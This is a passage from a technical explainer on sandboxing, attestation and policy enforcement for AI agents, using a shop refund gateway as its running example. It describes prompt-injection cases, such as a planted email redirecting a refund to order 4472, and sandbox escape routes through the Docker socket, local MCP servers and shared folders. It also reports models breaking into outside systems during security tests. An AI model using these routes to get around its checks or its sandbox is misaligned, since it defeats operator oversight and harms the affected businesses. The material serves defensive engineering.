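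**WebAssembly** is a compact instruction format that many languages can compile to. A module can read and write only its own block of memory, and can call only the functions that the host gives it. For refund rules, the host could pass in the arguments, take back a number for the verdict and provide no other functions. However, the runtime often shares the host's process, so a bug in the runtime or its compiler could expose the payment key. Running the runtime inside a confined worker adds a second boundary. Rules written in Python also need a Python interpreter compiled to WebAssembly, which puts much more code in the sandbox.

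A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel and only a few emulated devices. A hostile program that takes over this kernel is still inside the virtual machine. *Firecracker* (2020), a summary of the paper on AWS's microVM software, gives a start-up time of about 100 milliseconds, or 150 including the request to start it. Each microVM added about 3 MB of memory, compared with 131 MB for QEMU, a general-purpose emulator. *Tracekit Box* still gives a start-up time in the low hundreds of milliseconds.

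In the table, Firecracker starts faster than a container, but Huang and colleagues report that DeepSeek's microVMs start more slowly than its containers and use more memory. Which starts faster probably depends on how much each platform prepares in advance. DeepSeek can fit up to 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on one machine, so the stronger isolation of microVMs can reduce capacity by a factor of four.

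Start-up figures for an empty sandbox can also understate the delay. According to *Readie* (2026), which presents a faster sandbox for agents' code, existing sandboxes take a long time to load the packages and datasets that a program needs. Readie restores memory snapshots that already contain them. Refund rules may need no packages, though, and a host can start the next worker while the model is still writing. Even if the host doesn't start workers early, 20 checks at 100 milliseconds each would add two seconds to a task, and 20 at 6 milliseconds would add 0.12 seconds.

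### Docker Sandboxes

A microVM can isolate an agent that does larger jobs. Docker Sandboxes, for example, runs coding agents in a microVM, which Docker describes as the primary trust boundary. The agent has full control inside it, including administrator rights, so it can install packages and run its own containers. It can reach only what the developer shares from the rest of the machine. A proxy on the host adds credentials to outgoing requests, so the agent never holds them.

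Docker's *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026) compares building the same website on a laptop with and without the microVM sandbox. The build took 1 minute 44.62 seconds on the host and 1 minute 28.58 seconds in the sandbox. It attributes the difference to normal variation between runs. A single comparison can't measure the overhead precisely, but it suggests that the overhead is small for a long job.

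Start-up time matters more for short jobs. According to the same post, it adds up when dozens of sandboxes are created each minute, and the often-quoted figure of 125 milliseconds applies to Firecracker, whereas Docker uses its own virtual machine software. A refund check is a short job, so a microVM per check may be wasteful even where a microVM per agent makes sense. The hosting company could instead give each shop its own microVM and start a fresh confined worker inside it for every call.

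### Enforcing rules in the operating system

Sandboxes usually set fixed limits on file and network access. Two research systems also enforce more detailed rules below the agent, so the rules cover shell commands and scripts as well as tool calls.

In ActPlane, by Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), an agent or another program translates plain-language instructions into short rules, and small programs in the Linux kernel enforce the rules. One rule stops a commit unless the tests have passed since the last change to the source code. To apply rules that span several actions, ActPlane attaches labels to processes, files and network addresses. A process that reads a file of secrets gets a label, which spreads to its child processes and the files it writes. A rule can then block any process with that label from connecting to an outside address.

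The rules that ActPlane loads before the agent starts are the ones that matter for security. The agent can add restrictions later, but it can't weaken those rules. Their protection depends on the kernel and ActPlane's code inside it.

Zheng and colleagues tested 38 rules from real software projects on 190 recorded action sequences, 114 of which broke a rule. Some broke it through a direct tool call and others through a script or a hidden step in another file. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations, compared with 34% to 40% for three methods that inspect tool calls. Its advantage came mainly from the scripts and hidden steps, where the other methods detected few or almost no violations.

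For violations, the main score in that test also required the agent to comply after the system intervened. ActPlane got 75.8% of the 190 cases right, and the three other methods got 45.3% to 48.9%. When the agent got no explanation of which rule it had broken, ActPlane's score fell to 53.7%, although it detected almost as many violations. ActPlane also interfered wrongly in 18 of the 76 sequences that broke no rule, mostly because an AI model had written the rule too broadly.

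Detection rose to 94.7% after a model revised the rules using the missed cases. The revised rules were tested on those same cases, so they would probably miss new violations more often.

A second test used 361 workplace tasks that tempted or instructed an agent to do something harmful, such as copying credentials or changing financial records. A model wrote the rules from each task's description before the agent started. Without ActPlane, 106 tasks ended unsafely, and ActPlane stopped 78 of these, or 74%. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it. Some of the 28 it missed involved harmful messages or file contents, which ActPlane doesn't inspect. In others, the harm took place inside a separate service, such as a database, where ActPlane's kernel hooks couldn't detect it.

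The overhead was low. With 32 rules, replaying an agent's actions took 1.9% longer and building the Linux kernel took 6.5% longer. With 100 rules, the overhead was at most 8.4%.

For the shop, the most relevant result is the failures inside other services. Refund requests to the payment company are encrypted, so rules on system calls can check the connection but not the amount. Such rules could prevent every program except the gateway from connecting to the payment company, but the gateway would still need to compare the amount with 50.00.

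ClawLess starts from a more pessimistic assumption, that an agent can carry out sophisticated attacks and will eventually become malicious. Lu and colleagues define permissions for three levels: the monitor that enforces the rules, the agent, and an inner sandbox for scripts that the agent downloads. For every file, process or connection *e*, the permissions must satisfy

P(*e*, Sandbox) ⊆ P(*e*, Agent) ⊆ P(*e*, Monitor)

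so a downloaded script can never do more than the agent, or the agent more than the monitor. The permissions can change over time. For example, the agent may start with access to both a sensitive file and the internet, but lose the ability to send data out once it reads the file. A credential can be "visible" without being readable, which means that the agent can refer to it but never see its contents.

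ClawLess checks each configuration before use with a solver, a program that searches for violations of logical rules. If a developer lets the agent run a downloaded script outside the inner sandbox, the solver reports the conflict. ClawLess then translates the permissions into system-call rules and enforces them with a user-space kernel and programs in the host's kernel.

The solver checks the configuration but not the code that enforces it. Lu and colleagues assume that the monitor and the hardware have no vulnerabilities, though they acknowledge that no such software or hardware exists. They also report no performance measurements, so ClawLess is currently more useful for writing and checking permissions than as evidence of how well the enforcement works.

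### Sandboxes inside tool code

A sandbox around a whole tool server has to allow everything any of its tools may legitimately need. Adam and colleagues propose smaller sandboxes around individual actions, combined with automated analysis of the tool's code. Their example is a tool that writes a file but also sends usage statistics over the network, which its description doesn't mention.

The analysis covers every path the code could take and lists its effects, such as "writes a file" and "sends data over the network". If a project is confidential, the client can then refuse to call a tool that sends data over the network. But the analysis can't determine which file a future call will write to, so the tool's developer wraps the write in a small sandbox that takes a new set of allowed folders with each call. A second analysis confirms that the developer wrapped every such effect and that nothing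 in the code can change the allowed folders before they reach the sandbox. The client also needs proof that the server is running the analyzed code.

The researchers built a prototype for tools written in Rust and replayed three recorded sessions. Each had a harmless version and a version with one unwanted effect, such as publishing a secret key along with a project.

| Protection | Unwanted effects blocked | Harmless versions blocked |
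|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox around the tool server | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis and small sandboxes | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Three sessions illustrate the idea but are too few to estimate an error rate. The prototype was also given a suitable policy for each call rather than generating one itself. The paper reports no timings.

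Most of these small sandboxes are thin wrappers around standard library functions, so they run in the same process as the tool. Other code in that process could bypass them by calling the original functions, but the analysis rejects tools that do so. The analysis is therefore part of the trusted computing base. Adam and colleagues aim mainly to protect against negligent or confused tool developers. The method would be harder to apply to agent frameworks in Python. Python programs can change much more of their own behaviour while running, so a cautious analysis would reject more harmless tools.

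### Openings that developers leave in a sandbox

A sound sandbox can fail because of what its users connect to it. For example, developers sometimes give a container access to the Docker socket, which programs use to control Docker on the host, so that an agent can build software. According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, this would give the agent full access to the developer's environment. Docker Sandboxes avoid this by running a separate copy of Docker inside each microVM.

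Tool servers are another common way for an agent to act outside its sandbox. An agent in a Docker Sandbox can call MCP servers, but local ones run on the host with the host's permissions. If the shop registers a local server with a general command tool, the agent can use it to run commands outside the sandbox. Docker therefore advises users to treat local MCP servers as trusted parts of the host. Calls to these servers still need a policy check, because the microVM doesn't restrict what the servers do.

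Code can also leave the sandbox through shared folders. An agent that edits a developer's project directly can change files that later run automatically on the host with the developer's permissions, for instance when the developer builds the project or commits a change. Docker offers a mode in which the agent works on a private copy and the original is read-only, so the developer can review changes before accepting them. The agent can still read everything in the original folder, including any password files left there.

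Docker's sandbox has some openings by default. When a developer uses an SSH agent, a program that holds keys for logging in to other machines, Docker forwards access to it into the sandbox. The keys stay on the host, but any process in the sandbox can request a signature made with them. The default list of allowed network addresses also includes every service under `googleapis.com`, and a rule that allows reading pages from a whole domain also allows uploading a secret to it.

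Failed isolation can affect other organisations. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

Developers can catch some of these errors by testing the boundary from inside before loading any untrusted code. The policy worker's launcher could try to open an outside connection, read the payment configuration and write a file, and stop if any attempt succeeds. It should run this test at every start, because a system update or a new shared folder can change the result. Sandlock similarly checks which Landlock features are available and does not run if the kernel is too old to enforce its rules.

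## Trusted execution environments and attestation

All the sandboxes described so far depend on the machine that runs them. If the shop rents a server for its gateway, an administrator at the cloud provider may be able to copy the payment key from memory or change the limit from 50.00 to 5000.00, even if the gateway runs in a sandbox. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is hardware-protected memory designed to keep the machine's operating system and operator from reading or changing its contents, so it can protect a policy check from both.

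This matters even when the operator is honest. On an ordinary rented server, the hypervisor (the software that runs the virtual machines) can read and write all of their memory, and anyone who breaks into the hypervisor gets the same access. Cloud providers reduce the risk with background checks and access audits. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) points out that these controls are administrative and leave the hypervisor's access unchanged.

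### Enclaves and confidential virtual machines

An enclave protects part of a single program. With Intel's SGX, for example, developers move sensitive code into a region of memory that neither the operating system nor the rest of the process can read or change. If the shop put its policy code in an enclave, the receipt package couldn't alter the limit even though it runs in the same process. As with a separate gateway, the shop would also have to move the payment key and the code that uses it.

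A confidential virtual machine protects a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. AMD's version is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX. Existing programs usually run in one without much change, but everything inside becomes part of the trusted computing base.

In SEV-SNP, a security processor on the chip creates a separate encryption key for each virtual machine. The memory controller encrypts data leaving the processor and decrypts it on return, so a hypervisor that reads the gateway's memory gets only ciphertext. Encryption alone wouldn't stop the hypervisor from restoring an old page of memory, such as one from before the refund of order 4471. The hardware therefore keeps a table of each page's owner and checks it whenever software uses the memory.

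This protection doesn't cover data on the network or on disk, which needs its own encryption. The hypervisor can also stop the virtual machine at any time. If the gateway inside holds the only copy of the payment key, stopping the machine makes refunds fail closed.

### Attesting the gateway before it gets the payment key

Protected memory is little help if the operator starts a different program in it, such as a copy of the gateway with a limit of 5000.00. Attestation lets the shop check which program is running before it sends the payment key:

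1. The shop builds an image of the gateway that includes the limit of 50.00 but no payment key. It calculates the image's expected measurement, which is a hash.
2. The cloud provider starts the image in a confidential virtual machine, and the security processor measures what it actually loads.
3. The gateway creates a new key pair and contacts the shop's verifier, a program on a machine the shop trusts. The verifier replies with a fresh nonce.
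4. The gateway asks the security processor for a report and supplies a hash of the nonce and its own public key to include in it.
5. The security processor signs the report with a key derived from secrets set in the chip during manufacture.
6. The verifier checks the report.
7. If every check passes, the verifier encrypts the payment key with the gateway's public key and sends it.

In simplified form, step 6 might look like this:

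```python
def may_release_key(report, nonce, public_key):
    return (has_valid_amd_signature(report)
            and report.user_data == sha512(nonce + public_key)
            and report.measurement == EXPECTED_MEASUREMENT
            and not report.debug_allowed
            and report.firmware_version >= MINIMUM_VERSION)
```

A gateway with a limit of 5000.00 has a different measurement, so it can start but never receives the payment key. The nonce stops the operator from replaying an old report, and the public key's hash stops them from substituting their own key. The debug setting matters because debugging commands can give the host access to the machine's memory.

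Some firmware versions have known flaws, so the verifier must also require a minimum version. For example, researchers found that an administrator could load malicious microcode (low-level processor instructions) on AMD processors. AMD released a fix, and a virtual machine can confirm through its attestation report that the fix is installed.

The measurement covers only what the security processor loads at launch. If the gateway later reads its limit from a configuration file on the provider's disk, the operator can edit the file without changing the measurement. The shop can build the limit into the image, or sign the file and have the gateway check the signature.

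An attestation report also identifies software rather than a particular server. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with the usual encryption for web connections. An attacker could divert a connection to a compromised machine, and the client would accept it as the legitimate one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this. The affected systems included Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp.

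### Omega

By default, all code in a confidential virtual machine runs with the same privileges, so a compromised agent could access policy code running beside it. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a platform designed to add boundaries inside the virtual machine. Omega uses an SEV-SNP feature that divides one virtual machine into privilege levels and blocks code at a lower level from accessing memory reserved for a higher one.

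| Privilege level | What runs there |
|---|---|
| 0 (highest) | A monitor that measures other software as it loads and sets memory permissions |
| 1 | The platform for storage, networking and GPU access, and the orchestrator, which contains the policy engine |
| 2 | The agents and the language model |

Each agent also has its own address space and no direct network access. To call a tool, it sends a message to the orchestrator. The policy engine extracts the tool name and arguments, evaluates the rules, and either forwards the call or returns an error. In Omega's policy language, the shop's limit might read:

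```text
allow_refund :- functionIs("refund_order") ∧ le(argVal("amount"), 50)
```

If the levels work as designed, an agent can neither change this rule nor bypass it to send a refund. But the hardware doesn't separate packages within the same level, so if the shop imported its receipt package into the orchestrator, the package would again be on the same side of the boundary as the policy engine.

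Omega's attestation covers the GPU as well, because an ordinary confidential virtual machine leaves GPU memory exposed to the hypervisor. After each task, Omega measures the input, the user's policy and the result, and combines these measurements with stored ones of the model and the agent. The shop could then check which policy had applied to a refund. Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds, though Omega can reuse most of that work. Attesting each input and output added about 0.2 seconds.

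The orchestrator also keeps a log of tool calls, policy decisions and results. Omega creates the entries in protected memory and encrypts them before they reach the provider's disk, using a method that reveals any alteration. Its storage layer numbers the entries with a trusted counter, so it can detect if the operator replaces the log with an older copy. The operator can still delete the log, but Omega returns the relevant entries with each result, so the user has a copy of them.

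Bodea and colleagues tested the policies in five attack scenarios with mock tools. Without policies, planted instructions led the model to make a harmful call in 98% of cases. No attack succeeded with the policies in place, although in one scenario this relied on the user refusing a request for confirmation. The researchers wrote each policy for the attack it had to stop, so the results confirm that the engine applies its rules but don't show how it would handle unanticipated attacks.

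Blocking the harmful call didn't always lead the model to make the correct call for the original task. GPT OSS 120B made the correct tool call for 99% of prompts in normal use, 71.2% with planted instructions, and 81% with planted instructions and a policy. For the weakest of the three models, the figures were 76%, 18.3% and 27.3%.

A policy check took about 40 milliseconds, less than 2.5% of the time for a model request. Starting an agent took roughly 0.1 seconds, compared with about 18 seconds for a separate confidential virtual machine. On average, each agent turn took 36% longer than in ordinary containers, partly because the GPU's protected mode slows the model down.

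However, the prototype did not include the privilege levels or the measured start-up. The researchers estimated the overhead of the privilege levels separately, at 0.005% to 0.03% of total running time. The attack tests used planted text, and no hostile code tried to reach the policy engine. The results therefore support Omega's rules and speed, but support for its internal boundary comes only from the design.

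Omega's users have to trust AMD's and Nvidia's hardware, the monitor, a Linux-based platform and a Python orchestrator. Anderson's third requirement calls for complete verification, but this is far more code than a reviewer could verify completely. Bodea and colleagues also used Tamarin, a program for checking security protocols, to prove properties of the attestation protocol. The proofs assume that the hardware's reports are genuine, and the threat model excludes physical attacks, side channels and denial of service.

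### An attestation check without isolation

*Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that also includes steps called attestation and isolation, but neither uses protected hardware. In the attestation step, the worker that would run the tool sends a measurement of its code, a nonce, and an authentication code made with a secret key. The verifier calculates the authentication code for the expected measurement and compares it with the one the worker sent. The isolation step converts the request to text and hashes it in the same process.

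Ali and colleagues write that the isolation step "creates no process or memory boundary", and that the configuration that includes it measures attestation verification rather than containment. The attestation check did reject requests whose reports had the wrong measurement, including eight that had passed every policy rule.

If the shop ran the receipt package in that process, the package could still change a refund after every check had passed. Replacing the authentication code with a signature from real hardware wouldn't prevent that, because the package would still share memory with the request.

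A valid attestation check is therefore not evidence of containment. When a product's description mentions attestation, a buyer also needs to know what signs the report and which code shares memory with the policy check. The prototype's threat model excludes the hosts and hardware, so its attestation step does not protect against the shop's cloud provider.

### What a genuine report leaves open

Even with real hardware, a measurement identifies code without showing that the code is correct. Asad and colleagues describe it as "identity, not behavior". If a developer types 500.00 instead of 50.00, the shop's build produces an expected measurement for the faulty gateway, and the running gateway matches it. The same happens if the build includes a hostile package. The shop therefore still has to review its source code and dependencies before it approves a measurement.

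The protection also depends on what the shop puts in the protected memory. Moving the whole host application into a confidential virtual machine keeps the provider out, but the receipt package still shares the machine with the limit, as it would in an ordinary virtual machine. The gateway needs its own confidential virtual machine, or an internal boundary like the one designed for Omega. An attacker can also take over code after launch, for instance through a bug in the gateway's parser, without changing the launch measurement.

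Protected policy code can still make wrong decisions if its inputs are false. Suppose the shop's order database runs on an ordinary server at the same provider. An administrator there can raise the price of order 4471 or mark it as unrefunded, and the attested gateway will apply the rules to the altered record. Putting the database in protected memory helps only if its stored data is protected too. If the provider can restore last week's copy of the disk, even an encrypted one, it may be able to bring back a list of used nonces from before an approval was used. The gateway could then accept that approval again unless it had something like Omega's trusted counter.

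### Attacks on the hardware

Researchers have broken these protections several times in 2025 and 2026. The worst attacks for the shop forge attestation reports, because its verifier would then send the payment key to the wrong program.

Some of the attacks require physical access. TEE.fail, published in October 2025, used a device attached to a server's memory to observe encrypted data. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), a major cause is that the encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext, and fixing this requires new hardware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that the attack could extract a key that Intel's attestation depends on. The TEE.fail researchers told SecurityWeek that it also broke attestation for Nvidia's GPUs.

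AMD and Intel both replied that such physical attacks are outside what their products are meant to resist. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigation, and Intel did not change its earlier position in *TEE.fail* (2025). In December 2025, however, AMD released firmware fixes for another attack that needed physical access. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes the fixes as an extra layer of defence.

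A newer attack needs only brief physical access to the server and control of its software. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a device, built from about $159 of parts, that drops some writes to memory. The processor then reads old data, which still decrypts correctly. On Intel TDX, the researchers gave a malicious virtual machine the measurement of a trusted one, and Intel's stronger memory-integrity mode didn't prevent the forgery. They also read a victim's memory, but showed this only in the default mode, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

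Whether physical attacks should count depends on whom the shop distrusts. Asad and colleagues explain that SEV-SNP's design assumes that whoever holds the hardware won't attack it physically, but that whoever operates the hypervisor might be hostile, even though one cloud company usually does both. De Meulemeester and colleagues point to rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and legal orders as ways around the first assumption. Guards and locked server rooms make such attacks harder, as *TEE Anchor* points out, but the provider controls them. A TEE therefore protects better against an intruder in the hypervisor, or an administrator working remotely, than against the provider as a company.

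Attacks that use only software are harder to dismiss, because confidential virtual machines are meant to resist a malicious host. *Mior* (2026) presents an attack that leaves part of SEV-SNP's protection uninitialised at start-up, which lets the host read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports. The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the server's start-up firmware. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the memory attack worked in all 1,000 attempts on the one recent AMD chip the team tested. The team considers two older chip generations potentially affected, including the one used in Omega's test server.

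The same report covers Skyfall, which recovered a disk-encryption key from a test virtual machine. AMD lists security-processor firmware for Mior and microcode for Skyfall, both dated 12 August 2026. It planned to give server makers the platform firmware for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December, so customers may have to wait for their provider to install it. In August, Intel (2026) also released firmware updates for flaws in its TDX technology that it rated high severity.

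A side channel reveals secrets indirectly, for example through timing or the pattern of memory accesses. TDXRay, published in 2026, lets a malicious host trace which parts of memory a TDX virtual machine uses. Intel, in its *TDXRay* response (2026), says software inside the virtual machine can avoid the leak by following the company's programming guidance. AMD, in its own *TDXRay* response, classes the techniques as known and out of scope. For the shop, the comparison with 50.00 involves little secret information, but the code that handles the payment key should use a cryptographic library designed to resist side channels.

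Requiring recent firmware protects the shop from flaws that the manufacturer has fixed, but only if the attestation report is trustworthy. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes a software attack that extracts the root attestation secret from an older generation of AMD server chips. An attacker with that secret can forge reports that show up-to-date firmware, so the shop's verifier should reject that generation entirely. The shop can also limit the damage from a forged report by asking the payment company for a key that can only issue refunds, with a daily maximum that the payment company enforces on its own machines.

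## Errors that remain wherever the policy check runs

Suppose the shop has moved its gateway into attested, protected memory, where no hostile code can reach it. An employee asks the agent to handle the day's complaint emails. In one, a customer reports that the lamp in order 4471 arrived broken. Another, from the person who placed order 4472, contains a planted instruction to pay any lamp refund to that order instead. The model proposes `refund_order(order_id "4472", amount 40.00)`.

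Order 4472 exists, it cost 40.00, and nobody has refunded it. The gateway normally checks that the order belongs to the logged-in customer, but here the logged-in user is an employee, who may refund any order. The gateway therefore approves the refund and pays 40.00 to the wrong customer, even though isolation protected the verdict from tampering.

The mistake may also be hard to find later. Microsoft says its toolkit's audit log records what an agent attempted and whether the policy allowed it, but not whether the action achieved anything. An entry for order 4472 would look like any other approved refund.

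### Missing context about the request

The gateway made this mistake because the refund request didn't show whose complaint it was for. The shop can fix this by requiring every refund request to include a complaint number. The gateway then looks up who sent that complaint and rejects refunds for anyone else's order. The customer who placed order 4472 can still falsely claim that their own lamp broke, but shops with human staff have that problem too.

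Ali and colleagues measured how much this kind of context adds. They generated 2,000 synthetic requests, of which 1,093 were attacks, 555 were legitimate requests that a correct policy would permit, and the rest were harmless but outside the requester's permissions. The weakest configuration used role-based access control, which uses a person's job to decide which tools they may use. The next also checked the tenant, meaning the organisation whose data the request concerned. The external policy added a minimum trust level for delegated requests and a limit on a risk score.

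| Checks in place | Attacks blocked, of 1,093 | Legitimate requests denied, of 555 |
|---|---|---|
| Role-based control | 737 | 0 |
| Role-based control and tenant check | 790 | 0 |
| External policy | 815 | 26 |
| External policy with credential checks, attestation checks or both | 823 | 26 |

Over ten such sets of requests, the external policy blocked on average 6.2 percentage points more attacks than role-based control, but only 2.3 points more than the version with the tenant check. Most of the benefit therefore came from the tenant check, a single comparison that an ordinary access-control list can make. The external policy also wrongly denied about 4% of legitimate requests. In the set shown here, the rest of the policy blocked 25 more attacks and denied 26 legitimate requests.

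About a quarter of the attacks succeeded even with every check switched on. The success rate was 57.9% for attacks that planted false information in the agent's memory and 46.6% for prompt injection. Like the refund on order 4472, each of these requests used a permitted tool on permitted data in the requester's own organisation. The only sign of an attack was a raised risk score, which the policy calculated as

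R = 0.35 × prompt risk + 0.25 × user risk + 0.20 × compliance risk + 20 × (1 − trust)

The three risks range from 0 to 100 and trust from 0 to 1. The policy denied requests that scored above 75, but only 2.7% of the attacks scored that high. Lowering the limit to 60 blocked 92 more attacks but denied 77 more legitimate requests. With a limit of 25, the policy blocked nearly every attack but also 90% of the legitimate requests.

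The researchers designed both the attacks and the policy, so these percentages don't predict how a real deployment would perform. They also tested a gateway on AgentDojo, which other researchers created. This gateway had two rules. Anything with a destination, such as an email or a payment, had to go to a recipient named in the user's request or listed in the organisation's directory. High-risk actions, such as deletions, were allowed only if the user's request contained a matching word.

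The gateway blocked 523 of the 588 attacker goals that required an action with side effects, or 88.9%. It allowed every call needed for 91 of the 97 ordinary tasks. Most of the attacks it missed sent harmful content to an acceptable destination, such as a phishing link to a real colleague. Five of the six ordinary tasks it interfered with asked the agent to invite somebody whose email address appeared only on a web page. Accepting addresses from web pages would fix those tasks, but an attacker could then supply an address the same way.

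No live model generated the calls in either test. Ali and colleagues created the first set as structured records and replayed AgentDojo's reference calls for the second. The replay shows what the gateway blocks when an agent obeys a planted instruction exactly, but not how often a model would obey or whether it would find another way to carry out the instruction after a denial.

### Allowed calls that add up to harm

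A policy that checks each call separately can allow every step of a leak. In Microsoft's example, an agent may read a database and may also send Slack messages, so it can read the customer list and post it to a public channel. In another, the agent uses a permitted search tool to find a confidential personnel document, then summarises it in a permitted message. The toolkit doesn't connect the two calls. In April 2026, Microsoft listed policies that cover whole sequences of calls as planned work.

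For now, Microsoft suggests measures such as capping the number of tool calls and using patterns to search outgoing text for personal data. A pattern for email addresses would probably catch the raw customer list but miss a sentence such as "our biggest customer is about to cancel".

The shop's limit has a similar gap. A misled agent could refund 40.00 on each of a hundred orders, 4000.00 in total, and every call would pass. The gateway can prevent this by keeping its own daily total of refunds and asking an employee once the total exceeds, say, 500.00.

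### Commands that do something the policy didn't expect

A policy can also misjudge the effect of a single call. If the shop starts selling in pounds, a limit written for euros will approve a refund of 50.00 pounds, which is worth more than 50.00 euros. The arguments haven't changed, and the code runs as written.

Shell commands are much harder to judge than refunds, because even a short one can do almost anything. Jing (2026), in *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know*, tested a gate for Linux commands. A converter first turns each command into a structured record of the action, its targets and the targets' real locations after following any links. The gate then allows the action, denies it or refers it to a person. If the converter can't list a command's effects in advance, as with a pipeline of several programs, it marks the command as undecidable.

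The gate gave the expected verdict in all 61 cases of a fixed test, in both rounds. Jing also ran 65 scripts with and without the gate. 25 of them had an effect that the policy forbids when run without it, and none did with it. All eight harmless scripts still ran with the gate in place. Enforcing the same policy through AppArmor, a Linux feature that restricts which files a program can use, still allowed 8 of the 25 forbidden effects, partly because permission to write in a folder also lets a program destroy the folder's contents.

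To measure how much the tests would miss, Jing put 50 faults into the gate, one at a time, and the tests caught 46. The check is useful, but Jing wrote the gate, the test cases and the faults, so the same oversight may affect all three.

The gate has three limits that more rules of the same kind wouldn't remove:

- **It judges each statement separately.** One line can change the folders that Linux searches for programs, and the next can run `backup`. The gate doesn't use the first line to work out which program `backup` now refers to.
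- **It can't resolve a name without a path.** The operating system decides what such a name refers to when the command runs.
- **It covers only files.** A command that sends a web request to the payment company has no file as its target, so the gate has no basis for judging the request.

Jing also found that the gate misread some commands. At one stage, a command with broken syntax produced an empty list of arguments, so the gate found nothing to deny. It now refuses such commands. In another case, Jing relaxed a rule that had sent every command to a person when the gate found no target. This exposed a bug that the old rule had hidden. A stray space at the end of a quoted path kept the gate from finding the target, so a command that deletes a whole folder went from "ask" to "allow".

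Running the policy check in a separate process or protected memory would not have changed any of these verdicts. The shop can avoid most of the problem by giving the agent `refund_order` instead of a shell, because the check then has only two arguments to interpret.

### Rules that don't match or never load

Many policies select their rules by tool name. Suppose the shop's limit applies to `refund_order`, and a developer later registers the same function as `issue_refund` for a new agent. No rule covers the new name, so if the policy engine allows calls by default, a refund of 4000.00 goes through. Microsoft lists this as a way to bypass its toolkit by accident, and recommends strict mode, which denies any call without a matching rule. Microsoft also suggests matching names by pattern, but a pattern for "refund" would catch `issue_refund` and miss `send_money_back`, so strict mode protects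 better. The shop can also put the limit inside the function that pays refunds, where it applies whatever name the tool is registered under.

Microsoft's toolkit allows every tool call if its policy engine has no rules. A developer can easily cause this by adding the toolkit to an application and forgetting the policy files. According to Microsoft, the dashboard still shows the agent as "governed". The toolkit's permissive mode, meant for development, also allows every call if somebody leaves it on in production. A crash during evaluation is safer than a missing policy file because the toolkit denies a call when evaluation fails.

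Attestation doesn't catch this mistake, because a gateway built without rules still matches its expected measurement. Microsoft's `agt audit` command lists the loaded policies and flags permissive defaults. The shop can also repeat its test refund of 4000.00 under each registered tool name, which would catch a missing file or a renamed tool.

### What Microsoft's 60-prompt test measured

Microsoft's test of 60 prompts is easy to overinterpret. The violation rate was 26.67% with prompt instructions alone. With the toolkit's enforcement component, it was 0%, and all 15 legitimate requests still worked, according to the component's package page, *Agent Control Plane*.

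However, the test does not seem to have used a real model. Microsoft's *Benchmark*, which describes the test, states that the baseline "simulates an LLM with a safety prompt". It gives an average response time of 0.02 milliseconds, whereas a call to a language model usually takes a second or more. The 26.67% therefore describes the simulation, and a real model could do better or worse.

The 0% is easier to interpret. The rules allowed only read-only database queries and access to files in one folder. The attacks were requests for actions such as deleting a table or wiping a disk, sometimes with a false claim to be an administrator or a story about an emergency. The rules blocked them all because they check only the action, whatever justification comes with it, which is an advantage over prompt instructions.

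But the test counted a violation only when a prohibited action went through, so it couldn't detect harm from permitted ones. The package page gives `SELECT * FROM users`, which reads the whole table, as an example of a valid request. A query like that would be the first step in the Slack leak. The test also included no hostile code inside the process. Its 15 legitimate requests are too few to rule out false denials. Even if they were a random sample, a policy that wrongly denied 18% of legitimate requests would have about a 5% chance of allowing all 15.

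### Policies over sequences of calls

One response to these errors is a stateful policy, in which earlier calls and their results determine what the agent may do next. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe such a system from Google. In their example, also a refund, a user asks an agent to refund the person who sent them money last week. A list of allowed tools has to permit `send_money`, which lets a misled agent pay anybody any amount. A stateful policy can require the agent to read the list of transactions first, and then allow it to pay only a sender on that list, and only an amount that appears there.

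Sapien policies look like regular expressions, the patterns that programmers use to search text, but they describe tool calls instead of letters. For the shop's complaints, one might read:

```text
read_complaint(id="881")@complaint .
refund_order(order_id=PREDICATE(same_order))

def same_order(order_id):
    return order_id == complaint.result["order_id"]
```

The `@` saves the result of the first call, and the dot means "then". The agent has to read complaint 881 before it can pay, and it can refund only the order in that complaint, only once. The order number in the complaint record has to come from the shop's own database, because the attacker could set a number taken from the text of the email.

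Sapien has a language model write a new policy for each task. This model gets only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so text planted in an email can't normally influence it. If the user asks the agent to do whatever is on a to-do list, the policy has a gap that is filled in after the agent fetches the list.

To test the policies, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker had complete control of the agent, then checked whether any permitted sequence of calls would achieve the attacker's goal. With four models, Sapien ruled out 93% to 95% of attacks on AgentDojo, compared with 83% to 87% for a list of allowed tools. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, the attacks misused tools that the task itself needed. Sapien ruled out 62% to 85% of these attacks, while the list ruled out 22% to 35%.

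| Cost of Sapien | AgentDojo | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, compared with no policy | 1 to 5 fewer of 97 | Within 4% on the full set |
| Time to write each policy | 43 to 100 s | 148 s |
| Average time per task | 66 to 144 s, against 12 to 62 s without a policy | 679 s, against 548 s without a policy |

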